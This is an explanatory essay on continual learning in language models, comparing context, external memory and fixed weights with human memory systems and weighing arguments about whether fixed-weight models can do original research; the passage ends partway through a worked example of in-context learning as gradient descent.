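# Continual learning in language models and its bearing on novel research

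## Weights, context and human memory

Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skills from ongoing experience without losing what was learned earlier. People do this all their lives. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during a training phase, and afterwards their weights, the numbers that hold what they learned, normally stay fixed. Researchers disagree about whether this difference keeps the models from doing original research, and the disagreement is partly about how a model's stores of information compare with a person's.

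### One fact in two places

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Training then shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have made the right token more likely. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, a snapshot of the weights at the end of training captures what the model knows.

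*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". If the training text contains this sentence, the fact ends up in the model's weights. It is spread across a great many weights, which also hold other facts. During inference, when people use the trained model, the computer reads the weights to produce output but does not change them. If a user opens an empty chat and asks "Who did Plato teach?", the answer comes from the weights.

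Suppose the training text never contained the sentence and the user types it into the chat instead. It enters the context window, the stretch of text, measured in tokens, that a model can read at once while producing its next output. The model again answers the same question correctly. But the fact is gone when the user opens a new chat, because the weights never changed. Praise and correction are also lost. Transformer points out that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. A model whose weights don't change during use is a fixed-weight model.

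In 2020, OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that putting a handful of worked examples in the context window improves a model's performance on a new task without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. Each token the model writes is also added to the context, so the model can build on its own output. When it does this for a long time without new outside information, the process is a self-conversation.

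For some purposes, models use information better when it is in the context than when it is stored in the weights. A network that has seen a fact in only one direction during training, such as "A taught B", may answer "Who did A teach?" but fail on "Who taught B?", a failure that researchers call the reversal curse. With the sentence in the context, models readily answer either question. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training stores what the task at hand requires and tends to lose what the same sentence implies for other tasks. They found that a model did better on many such tests when a retrieval system put relevant past experiences back into its context. However, the retrieval was an "oracle" that always supplied the right experience, which a working system would have to find for itself. They also stress that training is good at combining a great many experiences into knowledge that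 carries over to related tasks.

Context windows are large but finite. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google model, could take in about 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels by Transformer's estimate.

### What an assistant keeps between sessions

ChatGPT and Claude can recall things from earlier chats through external memory, meaning files, notes or databases that a model writes and later reads back into its context. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two such mechanisms. During a chat, the assistant saves individual topics, such as a changed deadline or a preferred coding style. On paid plans, it can also search old chats through retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant text in a store and adds it to the context. Each project has a separate memory.

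ChatGPT works along similar lines. Since April 2025 it has drawn on all of a user's past conversations as well as on explicitly saved items, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. The feature does not keep every detail, and the assistant looks for past material only when this is likely to improve a response, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" selects what to keep. OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, show factual recall rising from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, which still leaves about one fact in six unrecalled.

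Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* that major platforms never update weights for an individual user, and what the platforms carry forward takes up limited space in the context window. When a single job outgrows the window, the software replaces older context with a summary so that work can continue. This process, called compaction, loses information. In Dennis and colleagues' test of a small open model on simulated programming conversations, accuracy on questions about the original conversation fell from 90.1% to 43.2% after one round of compaction followed by a stretch of new work.

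Something a user types today could also influence the weights of a later model, though it would be mixed in with everyone else's text and the developer would choose what to train on. OpenAI, for example, may use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, but by default it does not use those from business accounts. A model's weights are therefore fixed while people are using it, but they can differ from those of the company's later models.

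Developers retrain in bulk because training a network on new material alone tends to destroy earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies often retrain a network from scratch on old and new data together, despite the cost. Mixing old material into further training takes less computation, and training an adapter takes less still. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed, and the usual kind is called LoRA. Some experimental systems update some or all of their weights while working on a task, which is called test-time training. All these methods have to preserve the network's plasticity, its capacity to learn new things, which can decline as training goes on.

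### Fast and slow learning in the brain

The standard comparison is with a theory of human and animal memory called complementary learning systems. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) tried to explain an odd pattern in amnesia. In 1957 two clinicians reported on a patient, HM, who had lost large parts of both hippocampi (structures deep in the temporal lobes) in an operation. He could not form memories of new events and had lost his memories of the weeks and months before the surgery, but his intelligence and older memories seemed intact. Later studies found the same pattern in other patients, with the loss reaching back 15 years or more in severe cases. In three animal studies, animals that had lost the hippocampus did better on material learned well before the surgery than on material learned just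 before it. Fading alone does not explain this, so something must have happened to the older memories in the meantime.

According to the theory, the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus stores an event quickly by changing the connections among its neurons. It then repeatedly reactivates the event in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the connections there change a little each time. After enough repetitions, the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus. This process is called consolidation, and language model researchers have borrowed the term for moving what a model learned in context into its weights.

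Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give two reasons for the neocortex to learn slowly. First, a single experience is only one sample from the world, and small steps average over many samples. Second, the best value for each connection depends on all the others, so the signals for adjusting them are weak and noisy early in learning. A large, sudden change made to fit one new item would also disrupt what the network already holds. *EPS mid-career prize*, a review of how people learn words, gives an example. A trained word-recognition network that is then taught only a new word will overwrite old ones, whereas a person can pick up at least parts of the new word quickly. Animals still need to learn some things from a single experience, such as meeting a lion at a watering hole.

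The hippocampus avoids this problem by giving each event its own pattern of activity, distinct even from those of similar events (pattern separation). Later, part of the scene is enough to bring back the rest (pattern completion), so seeing the watering hole brings back the memory of the lion. When rats rest or sleep, neurons that fired in sequence while the animals ran through a place fire again in the same order, about 20 times faster (replay). The best evidence that replay contributes to consolidation is that disrupting the bursts of activity that carry it impaired consolidation in rats.

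Kumaran and colleagues also cite findings that replay favours rewarded places and sometimes joins pieces of different routes into a shortcut the animal never took. In *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects*, Liu, Ranganath and O'Reilly (2024) use a behavioural study of people and a simulation to argue that sleep stabilises memories and integrates information across separate learning episodes. Most researchers now accept that sleep plays an active part in preserving memories, according to *Does overnight memory consolidation support next-day learning?*, although that review notes dissent. According to *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, the field has abandoned the idea of a simple transfer and now holds that memories change in kind as they reorganise, and that the hippocampus can stay involved.

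The theory had to change after an experiment with rats in an "event arena". Over several weeks of repeated sessions, the rats learned that each of six flavours signalled food at a particular spot. They then learned two new pairs from one exposure each, and remembered them even when the hippocampus was removed only two days later. They did not learn this quickly in an unfamiliar arena. Kumaran and colleagues therefore dropped the claim that the neocortex inherently learns slowly. In their revised account, it learns quickly when new information fits what it has already learned, and slowly when the two conflict.

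### Where the comparison with models holds

Like human memory, a language model has one store that takes in new information at once (the context) and another that slowly accumulated general knowledge (the weights). Dennis and colleagues and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) both compare the context to the hippocampus and the weights to the neocortex. Lampinen and colleagues add that the context and the hippocampus have a similar function. Rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty still headed for the food or water later, once they needed it, and in some experiments damage to the hippocampal region impaired this kind of learning. Text in a model's context can likewise be used later for a new purpose.

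The comparison between the context and the hippocampus is loose, however. The hippocampus stores events by physically changing connections, and the changes can last for months or years. The context disappears when the session ends, which makes it more like working memory, the few things a person has in mind at a given moment. *A Theory of Appropriateness* likens in-context learning to both the hippocampus and working memory. External memory lasts between sessions, but separate software has to find the right note, whereas the brain retrieves memories by pattern completion.

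More important, a deployed model's slow store, its weights, does not change at all. Patients with hippocampal damage still improve over several sessions at gradual skills such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, but a model with fixed weights doesn't improve this way between sessions unless notes help it do so. The popular comparison with amnesia therefore overstates how well models learn across sessions, although they can hold more new text word for word than it suggests.

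People also seem to learn sequences of tasks differently from networks. Van de Ven and colleagues cite experiments in which humans did better when they practised one task at a time than when the tasks were mixed. Artificial networks do better with mixed tasks. So an internal version of the mixed training that networks need probably does not fully explain what protects people from forgetting.

Complementary learning systems theory explains why a learner with a slow store also needs a fast one. It is less informative about whether a learner with a very large fast store needs its slow store to keep changing. Kumaran and colleagues hold that a hippocampus would not be enough on its own, since its capacity is limited and it generalises poorly. But a language model's context works together with weights already trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The theory concerns animals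 that begin life with almost everything still to learn, and it was never meant to cover a learner that starts with so much knowledge.

### Three things called continual learning

Machine-learning researchers use "continual learning" fairly precisely to mean learning step by step from data whose distribution changes over time, so that new learning adds to the old. van de Ven and colleagues argue that this involves more than one problem. A network that never forgot anything could still adapt slowly, or fail to use one task to help with another, as learning the piano helps with the violin. In arguments about language models, people use the term for three different things, and those who disagree often have different ones in mind.

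**Keeping information** means that a fact, event or preference from earlier is available later. This can be tested by asking a question about it, and external memory already provides a fair amount of this ability.

**Gaining skill** means getting better at a kind of task through practice, including on cases that did not come up in the practice. Amnesia shows that people can gain skill even when their ability to learn facts is impaired, because the patients who improve at mirror tracing cannot learn arbitrary new facts normally. Studies of language models can blur this distinction. Dennis and colleagues use "procedural memory" to mean lessons from a model's earlier mistakes, and they test it by asking questions about those lessons. One of their example lessons is that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new(), although it does have one. A model could remember that lesson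 perfectly, and score for it on the test, without being any better at programming.

**Building new concepts** means acquiring a new way of dividing up a subject that makes sense of later facts and skills. The event-arena result suggests that this is difficult. In simulations that Kumaran and colleagues describe, a network that knew about birds and fish quickly learned about a new bird that flies. It took much longer to learn about a bird that swims and does not fly, and it had to keep training on the old examples at the same time to avoid losing them. If large language models behave the same way, the ideas that fit worst with existing knowledge are the hardest to get into the weights. They may not be as hard to use from the context, because people usually pass on new concepts in words, which fit in a context window.

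### Three grades of novel research

"Novel research" also needs to be divided into grades, because models may be able to do one kind but not another. The memory research above includes an example of each of the three grades.

- **Grade (a): solving a problem that others posed.** The event-arena rats consolidated memories faster than the theory allowed. That was a known puzzle, and the simulations with birds and fish offered an answer to it.
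- **Grade (b): finding a question or connection that nobody asked for.** *Latent learning* ties the reversal curse in language models to experiments from 1929 on rats in mazes. Nobody seems to have set this as a problem. Much of the contribution lies in seeing that the two belong together.
- **Grade (c): building a concept or programme that others then work within.** The 1995 paper on complementary learning systems did this. Two decades later Kumaran and colleagues were amending it, and engineers now design memory for language models in its terms. Even so it did not come from nowhere, as its authors trace parts of it to work that David Marr published in 1971.

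The boundaries are blurry. Solving a posed problem may require a new concept, and a connection that looks minor can grow into a research programme.

The grades differ in how success is judged. A verifier is whatever judges a proposed idea: a proof checker, a test, an experiment, a person or another model. Problems of grade (a) often come with a verifier, because whoever posed the problem usually said what would count as a solution. Grade (b) needs someone to judge whether the connection is true and whether it is interesting, and judging interest is much harder to automate. Success at grade (c) depends on what other researchers do over the following years. Evidence about recent models will therefore accumulate first at grade (a), whatever the models can do. If a model released last year has had no grade (c) success, that is weak evidence that fixed weights rule one out.

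## The case that research requires changing weights

Several writers hold that a language model cannot do original research while its weights stay fixed. Their reasoning fits into a single argument:

- **The concepts premise:** original research needs new concepts that build on one another.
- **The accumulation premise:** a fixed-weight model cannot accumulate such concepts.
- **The conclusion:** a fixed-weight model cannot do original research.

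None of these writers states the argument in exactly this form, and most defend only part of it. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The concepts premise is true almost by definition for grade (c), where the new concept is the achievement. It is more doubtful for grade (a), because existing concepts may be enough to solve a problem that someone has already posed. Weights do not change during use, but the accumulation premise also implies that neither the context window nor external memory can make up for this, and most of the disagreement is about that implication.

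### Learning on the job

By June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use language models in producing his show. They tidied transcripts, picked out clips to post and helped him write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and how they themselves worked, but the models never improved in this way. This led him to think that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and get better with practice, and that raw intelligence matters less.

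He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and sending them away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody learns to play, however good the notes become, but users have no other way to teach a model anything.

Patel grants that models learn something within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he replaced them with his own, its suggestions could become good. The model lost this feel for his style when the session ended, and he doubts that compaction, which condenses a session into a summary, can save it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, often undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well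 as a person does by 2032.

An *AI 2027* author replied to Patel with even odds by the end of 2028, arguing that AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, companies get there gradually by adding a round of further training every week, and later every day, with more and more data from real jobs.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees about the nature of the gap. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, could work the same way. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking. He also expects companies to fully automate AI research before models match the best people at learning from few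 examples. If he is right, at least AI research does not require human-like learning on the job.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejected that possibility. He wrote that people have looked for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and that an automated researcher would have to find it while lacking a basic ability that children have. He also took the companies' spending as a sign of what they expect, since they pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, which would be pointless if models were about to pick up such skills by themselves.

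One of Patel's examples comes from laboratory science. A biologist told him that part of her work was looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that training a network to do this would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, the work is full of small tasks like this, and nobody will build a training pipeline for each one.

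The argument about children is weaker than the macrophage example, because engineers regularly build machines that do things the engineers cannot, so a researcher can discover how to produce an ability without having it. To rule out the automated researcher, one would have to show that this particular discovery takes skills that come only from long practice. The macrophage example does show why a fixed-weight model might be a weak colleague in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the model would be bad at having ideas.

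By June 2026, Patel was presenting the opposing case himself in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months of experience could fit into a context window, with no need to change the weights. He answers that companies now train models by letting a thousand copies attempt the same task in identical simulated settings. This works for programming but not for winning an election or building a business, because nobody can rerun those a thousand times. He leaves open whether skill gained in simulations will carry over.

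His other complaint is that serving users does almost nothing to improve the model, even though it takes up, by his estimate, 30–50% of an AI company's computing. Yet only real use reveals what goes on inside organisations and which mistakes the model makes there. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He also holds that moving experience into the weights compresses it and that compression helps a learner generalise. This last claim bears most directly on new concepts, since forming a concept is largely a matter of finding one idea that covers many cases.

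In the same essay, Patel concedes that experience in context could turn models into Einsteins, but writes that the gains would be lost unless they got back into the weights. A discovery outlasts the session if the model wrote it down, but the know-how the model built in that session is lost. This version of the argument therefore supports the accumulation premise for skill, and it reaches its conclusion only if important research takes more know-how than one session can build.

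### Hunches that nobody can write down

In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee applies a similar idea to insight. He begins with a small experiment using an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012 about a maple syrup theft. He pasted five paragraphs into ChatGPT, which suggested two other writers as the author. After he added four more paragraphs, it confidently named him but could not point to any phrase or habit that gave him away.

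Lee takes this to show that models, like people, have implicit knowledge, things they know but struggle to explain. People constantly form new hunches, and a scientist searches experimental data for patterns that might lead to a new idea, but a model gains nearly all its implicit knowledge in training. It can recognise writers who were well represented in the training data, but is much less able to learn a new writer's style.

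The problem gets worse when a job no longer fits in the context window. Newer agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) keep their working state in files so that a fresh copy can take over. The investor Marc Andreessen, who admires this design, said that "your agent is just its files". Lee regards that as the weakness. He imagines an office where a temp agency sends a different worker every week, each of them competent and careful to leave good notes. This might work for a receptionist, but it would fail in jobs that take months to learn. When Lee was an intern at Google in 2010, his first task took only a few lines of code, but he had to read for weeks before he could write them.

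Lee raises an objection to his own argument. A model reads in seconds what takes a person hours, so it could leave far more detailed notes and go through hundreds of handovers in the time a person needs for one. He accepts that agents may make progress this way even on fairly hard problems. But speed does not help with knowledge that never gets into the notes. After more than 20 years of writing about technology and economics, Lee could not hand his job to a colleague by writing down what he knows, because much of it consists of vague associations and half-formed theories, where his publishable ideas often start. He has a hunch that the same is true of scientists.

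His argument combines two claims. The first is that models form few new hunches from what they read during use. Patel's essay-writing sessions count against a strong version of this claim, because the models picked up a style from his rewrites. The second is that hunches are lost when one model hands its work to another. This is true if the outgoing model can pass on only its conclusions, but files can also hold the raw material. A successor that reads the same nine paragraphs, or the same tables of results, may form the same impression even if no one has put it into words. How much this helps depends on how much material the successor can read and use at once.

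Human science also depends on handovers. Researchers retire and take their hunches with them, and their successors start from papers, data and a few years of supervision. But those successors have a whole career to form their own hunches, and Lee thinks a fixed-weight model lacks that opportunity. One of his readers asked for a testable definition of an "automated AI scientist" that had not already been met. The request is fair because Lee doesn't say which result would prove him wrong.

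### A hundred years in a sealed datacenter

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning, gave the most detailed argument for the accumulation premise in 2026. He thinks discussions of language models treat continual learning too narrowly, as keeping track of information. His example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from random weights and with no expert games to copy. As it played, a training rule kept changing its weights, and it built on what it had already learned. He thinks a human brain learns in broadly the same way over a lifetime. Humanity as a whole invented language, mathematics and science with no outside source of training data.

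Byrnes argues that keeping information is very different from building new concepts. He says that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert she could become after 20 years in a field, and that no context window could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5.

His main thought experiment borrows the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Suppose the geniuses were real people, sealed off from the outside world in a virtual reality for the equivalent of 100 years. By the end, they would have developed new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He asks whether a large number of fixed-weight models could do the same.

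To answer this, Byrnes imagines putting a whole textbook, on a science wildly different from anything in the training data, into a model's context window without changing the weights. He is sure that the model could not understand, criticise and build on the field. If he is right, longer context windows will not be enough for the sealed datacenter, because its occupants would have to work with many such sciences, each building on earlier ones. He accepts that future models might reproduce what the geniuses do in their first minute.

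This is his opinion, not an experimental result. Nobody can run the hundred-year version, but researchers can test something close to the textbook version by giving a model material about an unfamiliar or invented subject and asking questions it can't answer just by looking things up. The thought experiment also sets an extreme standard, because new research programmes seldom start so far from what people already know. Even the 1995 theory of complementary learning systems built on earlier work.

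### Can a network imitate a learner?

Byrnes rejects the idea that language models may have picked up the process of learning from the vast record of people learning things in their training data. In his example, a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error, learns Breakout over a million steps. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, is trained to predict each of its moves, and then the transformer's weights are fixed. Byrnes argues that the transformer would not go on improving as the deep Q network would have.

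An ideal predictor that could consider every possible program would discover the game-player's learning rule and run it. A transformer can only learn the closest approximation that a transformer with fixed weights can compute. Using only the temporary values it computes while reading, it would have to reproduce what the game-player achieved by changing its weights over millions of steps. Byrnes considers this hopeless in practice, even if the transformer can also write out long chains of reasoning. He says the only practical way to find out what a large learning process will produce is to run it, which means changing real weights.

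He makes an exception for short stretches of learning, citing von Oswald and colleagues (2022) on how in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updates. A model can therefore imitate a person, Joe, as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because the training text contains people who know it. But it cannot imitate the process that changes Joe during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years of work on an unknown field.

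The most direct evidence against Byrnes is a result called algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues reported in 2022. They recorded reinforcement learning agents improving at many related tasks, and trained a transformer to predict the agents' actions from long stretches of the records. With its weights fixed, the transformer then got better by trial and error at tasks that were not in its training data. Byrnes is hesitant to take the result at face value. Even if it holds, it covers a small part of the question, because the new tasks were close variants of the old ones, such as finding a goal at a new spot in the same kind of room. The transformer mainly had to work out which variant it was facing. Still, fixed weights evidently do not rule out learning by trial and error, though how far such learning can go remains open.

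Readers of Byrnes's argument raised a more theoretical objection. Bayesian learning begins with a range of hypotheses and shifts belief towards those that fit the evidence. Researchers have conjectured that both ordinary training and in-context learning approximate this process, so one reader asked why in-context learning should be inferior to ordinary training. Byrnes answered that Bayesian inference can do no better than the hypotheses it starts with. For a really new science, he thinks, the true hypothesis lies far outside the range available to a fixed-weight model, however long the context.

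The same reader suggested that a model could get round this by learning as much as possible in context and using that to write new training text. Its developers could then train a model on the text and repeat the cycle. Byrnes replied that the continual learning would then come from the program that runs the training. He did not say that the cycle would fail, so his claim is narrower than it first appears and doesn't apply to systems whose developers keep retraining them. He also warns against taking it to mean that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence.

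Another reader described an agent with fixed weights that keeps acquiring facts, such as a user's favourite colour, by storing them in a database and looking them up when needed. Byrnes said that this was not what he meant by real continual learning. The reader found the restriction arbitrary, since the database could in principle hold a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. But an agent that had produced those textbooks would already have done a great deal of original research, so the example assumes that a fixed-weight agent can do such research, which is the point in dispute. The real test is whether the agent could read the first of its new textbooks and use it to write the second.

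A third objection is that having concepts is different from gaining them. A commenter argued that if continual learning gave a system real understanding, a copy frozen at that moment would have it too. So if today's frozen models seem shallow, the cause may be how they learned in the first place rather than the freezing. Freezing would still limit how far a model could go beyond its starting point, but the starting point might be the larger problem.

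### A world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", a claim they call the "big world hypothesis" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says every agent therefore has to work with a severe approximation of the world. He argues that the best approximation is tuned to the part of the world the agent is in, so the agent must adjust it when it meets something new.

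A larger model still has this limit, because the world contains other agents. Javed points out that two of the largest systems in existence could not fully model each other. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalizes this idea by treating the agent as part of its environment, so the limit holds whatever the agent's capacity.

Javed extends the argument to scientific revolutions. He says that someone who changes a field absorbs what others know, then builds new abstractions from experience, plans with them and finds new knowledge. Existing human knowledge cannot supply these abstractions, because it reflects the old way of seeing things. In his view, current systems lack this skill completely. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change," when an interviewer mentioned that assistants store memories and learn in context.

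Javed is more accommodating, accepting that some learning can stay in the context but insisting that the weights must also be able to change. His example is people who lose the sense of how their body is positioned. At first they cannot walk. Over two or three years they relearn by watching their feet, which means replacing something that had been true for decades.

In Sequoia Capital's conversation with Sutton and Javed, one interviewer said that companies had successfully trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers keep correcting such simulators against the real world, and that an agent should be able to do this for itself. Another interviewer said that nobody builds a rocket by trial and error alone, and that people get most of their abstract knowledge from school. Sutton and Javed agreed that agents need to plan and imagine, and that learning from human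 culture is part of experience.

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a rival view, the "Platonic representation hypothesis". It holds that as models grow and solve more tasks, fewer possible solutions remain, so the models come to represent reality in the same way. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, if this is right, an agent with broad enough training might cope with the real world without further learning. Much recent work implicitly assumes this view, and much older work assumes Sutton and Javed's.

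Even if the world is as big as they say, an agent only has to keep adapting, and a model can adapt to new results by reading them into its context. The argument needs a separate reason why that is not enough. It also applies less to fields like mathematics, where facts do not go out of date as they do for companies or viruses. Sutton himself treats games and mathematics as different because the system already has the rules and can plan with them. He finds no convincing case of a system that learned the rules of its world and then planned with them. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, and their interviewers work for a venture capital firm, so they have a stake in the claim that current models are missing something.

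### The comparison with amnesia

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why language models had apparently made no major breakthrough, although tens of millions of people had used them seriously. One possible reason he gives is that "Frozen NNs are amnesiacs." People with anterograde amnesia cannot form new lasting memories, and he knows of none who ever produced a major novelty. Models may likewise be unable to move far from what they already know. He thinks this could be the whole answer, though he also suggests that models lack the background thinking people do at rest, and sketches a "daydreaming loop" to supply it.

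This historical observation is weak evidence. Severe amnesia and major novelties are both rare, so one would expect few or no people with amnesia to have produced a major novelty, even if amnesia had no effect on creativity. Amnesia also makes it hard to hold a job or remember which experiments one has run, so a scientist with amnesia might fail despite still being able to have new ideas. Clinical studies are more informative because they test creative thinking directly.

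Duff, Kurczek and colleagues (2013), in *Hippocampal amnesia disrupts creative thinking*, gave the Torrance tests, which measure creative thinking with words and drawings, to people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and severe memory loss. The patients did significantly worse on both parts than healthy people of similar background. At first sight, these results support Gwern.

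But each Torrance task lasts only minutes. If amnesia harmed creativity just by preventing ideas from building up over months, the harm should barely show on such a test. Duff and colleagues instead think the hippocampus helps people combine and recombine what they already know, so damage to it interferes with thinking as it happens. Weights that stay fixed during use do not obviously cause the same problem, since a model can still combine what is in its context and its weights.

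In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked five amnesic patients and ten matched controls to imagine ten scenes, such as lying on a beach or visiting a museum, and describe them in detail. The patients averaged 27.54 out of 60 for richness, and the controls averaged 45.06. The patients' scenes came in fragments that did not fit together in space.

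Forgetting during the task does not seem to explain this. The patients had a reminder of the scenario in front of them, and they did not repeat themselves. Hassabis and colleagues also gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells that matched the scene, in case he couldn't recall what such places contain, but he did no better. The strongest evidence is patient P01, who was severely amnesic yet imagined new scenes as well as his controls did. So a person can lose the ability to form lasting memories without losing this kind of imagination.

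Later work suggests a reason for the exception. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, report that P01 had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus and that the remaining tissue was still active. According to *Scene construction in developmental amnesia*, he used the remaining tissue in his right hippocampus when he imagined scenes. Imagination thus seems to depend on working hippocampal tissue, and P01 had enough to imagine but not enough to remember normally.

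Researchers disagree about how broadly hippocampal damage impairs the ability to combine memories in new ways. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, a review, concludes that people need the hippocampus to turn stored memories into new combinations. *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) suggests a narrower impairment. Six amnesic patients and ten controls read about a man in a plane crash and made up two alternative versions of his day. Every version from both groups was coherent, logical and new. The groups differed when they chose from a list of changes that the man might have dwelt on afterwards. Patients picked an average of 3.0 changes that did not require picturing a scene and 1.5 that did, while controls picked about the same number of each.

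So these patients could take a story apart and put it together in a new way, as long as they did not have to imagine a scene. Mullally and Maguire note that both groups scored near the maximum, so the task may have been too easy to reveal smaller deficits. The task is also very different from research. But the result counts against the idea that amnesia by itself prevents people from making new combinations.

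Some amnesic patients have continued to do creative work. One is LSJ, a *New Yorker* cover illustrator described in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*. In 2007, when she was 57, a brain infection destroyed almost all of her hippocampus on both sides, along with neighbouring areas. She later returned to drawing. Her case shows that a person can still produce work with a skill built up over decades after losing nearly all ability to form lasting memories. It does not show that someone in her condition could develop a new style over years, and nobody would count her later pictures as a major novelty in Gwern's sense.

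The larger problem is that amnesia is the wrong comparison. Hippocampal damage removes the fast store and leaves a slow one that can still learn, whereas a fixed-weight model has a working fast store and a slow one that no longer changes. The closest human counterpart would be someone with a healthy hippocampus whose neocortex could no longer learn. The clinical studies do not describe such a person, so they provide little evidence about whether a fixed-weight model can produce something new.

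### Which research each argument would rule out

The writers rely on different premises, and their arguments, if sound, would exclude different kinds of research.

| Argument | What it needs | Research it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Patel: models do not learn on the job | The accumulation premise, for skill more than for concepts | Work of any grade that depends on long practice in one setting |
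| Lee: hunches do not survive a handover | Both premises, with hunches as the source of new concepts | Most of grades (b) and (c), where someone has to notice what nobody asked about |
| Byrnes: context cannot replace weight changes | The accumulation premise, for long chains of new concepts | Grade (c), when the new field lies far from the training data |
| Sutton and Javed: any fixed approximation falls short | Both premises, and a reason why adapting in context is not enough | Grade (c), chiefly where the rules of the subject are unknown |
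| Gwern: amnesiacs do not innovate | Neither premise directly, but a close likeness between models and amnesic patients | Grades (b) and (c), and any posed problem whose solution lies far from existing knowledge |

Gwern's argument is the broadest and the easiest to refute, since one clear major novelty from a fixed-weight model would be enough. Many such results would not refute Byrnes's argument, because a model could solve famous open problems or connect two existing fields without building one new science on top of another. To refute it, fixed-weight models would have to develop a series of new concepts over a long period, each depending on the last, without any of them being trained into the weights.

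Patel's and Lee's arguments are harder to test against a list of discoveries, because they concern how a worker becomes good at research in a particular place. The natural test is to give a model the same long project twice, once with its accumulated notes and once with its weights trained on that experience, and compare the results. If the model does as well with notes, the accumulation premise fails for that kind of work, even if training the weights helps with other work.

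## The case that context, notes and retraining are enough

People who reject the accumulation premise mostly agree that a model's weights stay fixed during use. They argue that the model can still learn, because what it learns can go into the context window during a task, into files between tasks, and into the weights of a successor a few months later.

### Learning without changing a weight

Training usually adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that would reduce the error on some examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can carry out such a step on examples in its context without changing its own weights.

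A very small learning problem shows how. A learner is given two input-output pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4). It predicts an output by multiplying the input by a single number, w, which starts at 0. It then has to predict the output for the input 3. Both examples fit w = 2, so the right answer is 6.

Ordinary gradient descent changes w. While w is 0 every prediction is 0, so the errors are the full outputs, 2 and 4. The method multiplies each error by its input, adds the results and scales the sum by a step size, here 0.1:

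$$w = 0 + 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1.0$$

The prediction for 3 is therefore 1.0 × 3 = 3.0. This is only halfway to 6, because the learner has taken a single step.

Attention, the operation that lets one token in a transformer draw on the others, gives the same number without ever changing w. Each example supplies a key and a value, and the new input supplies a query. The model multiplies each key by the query to see how well they match, and adds up the values in proportion to the match. If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs and the query is 3, the result is:

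$$0.1 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 3.0$$

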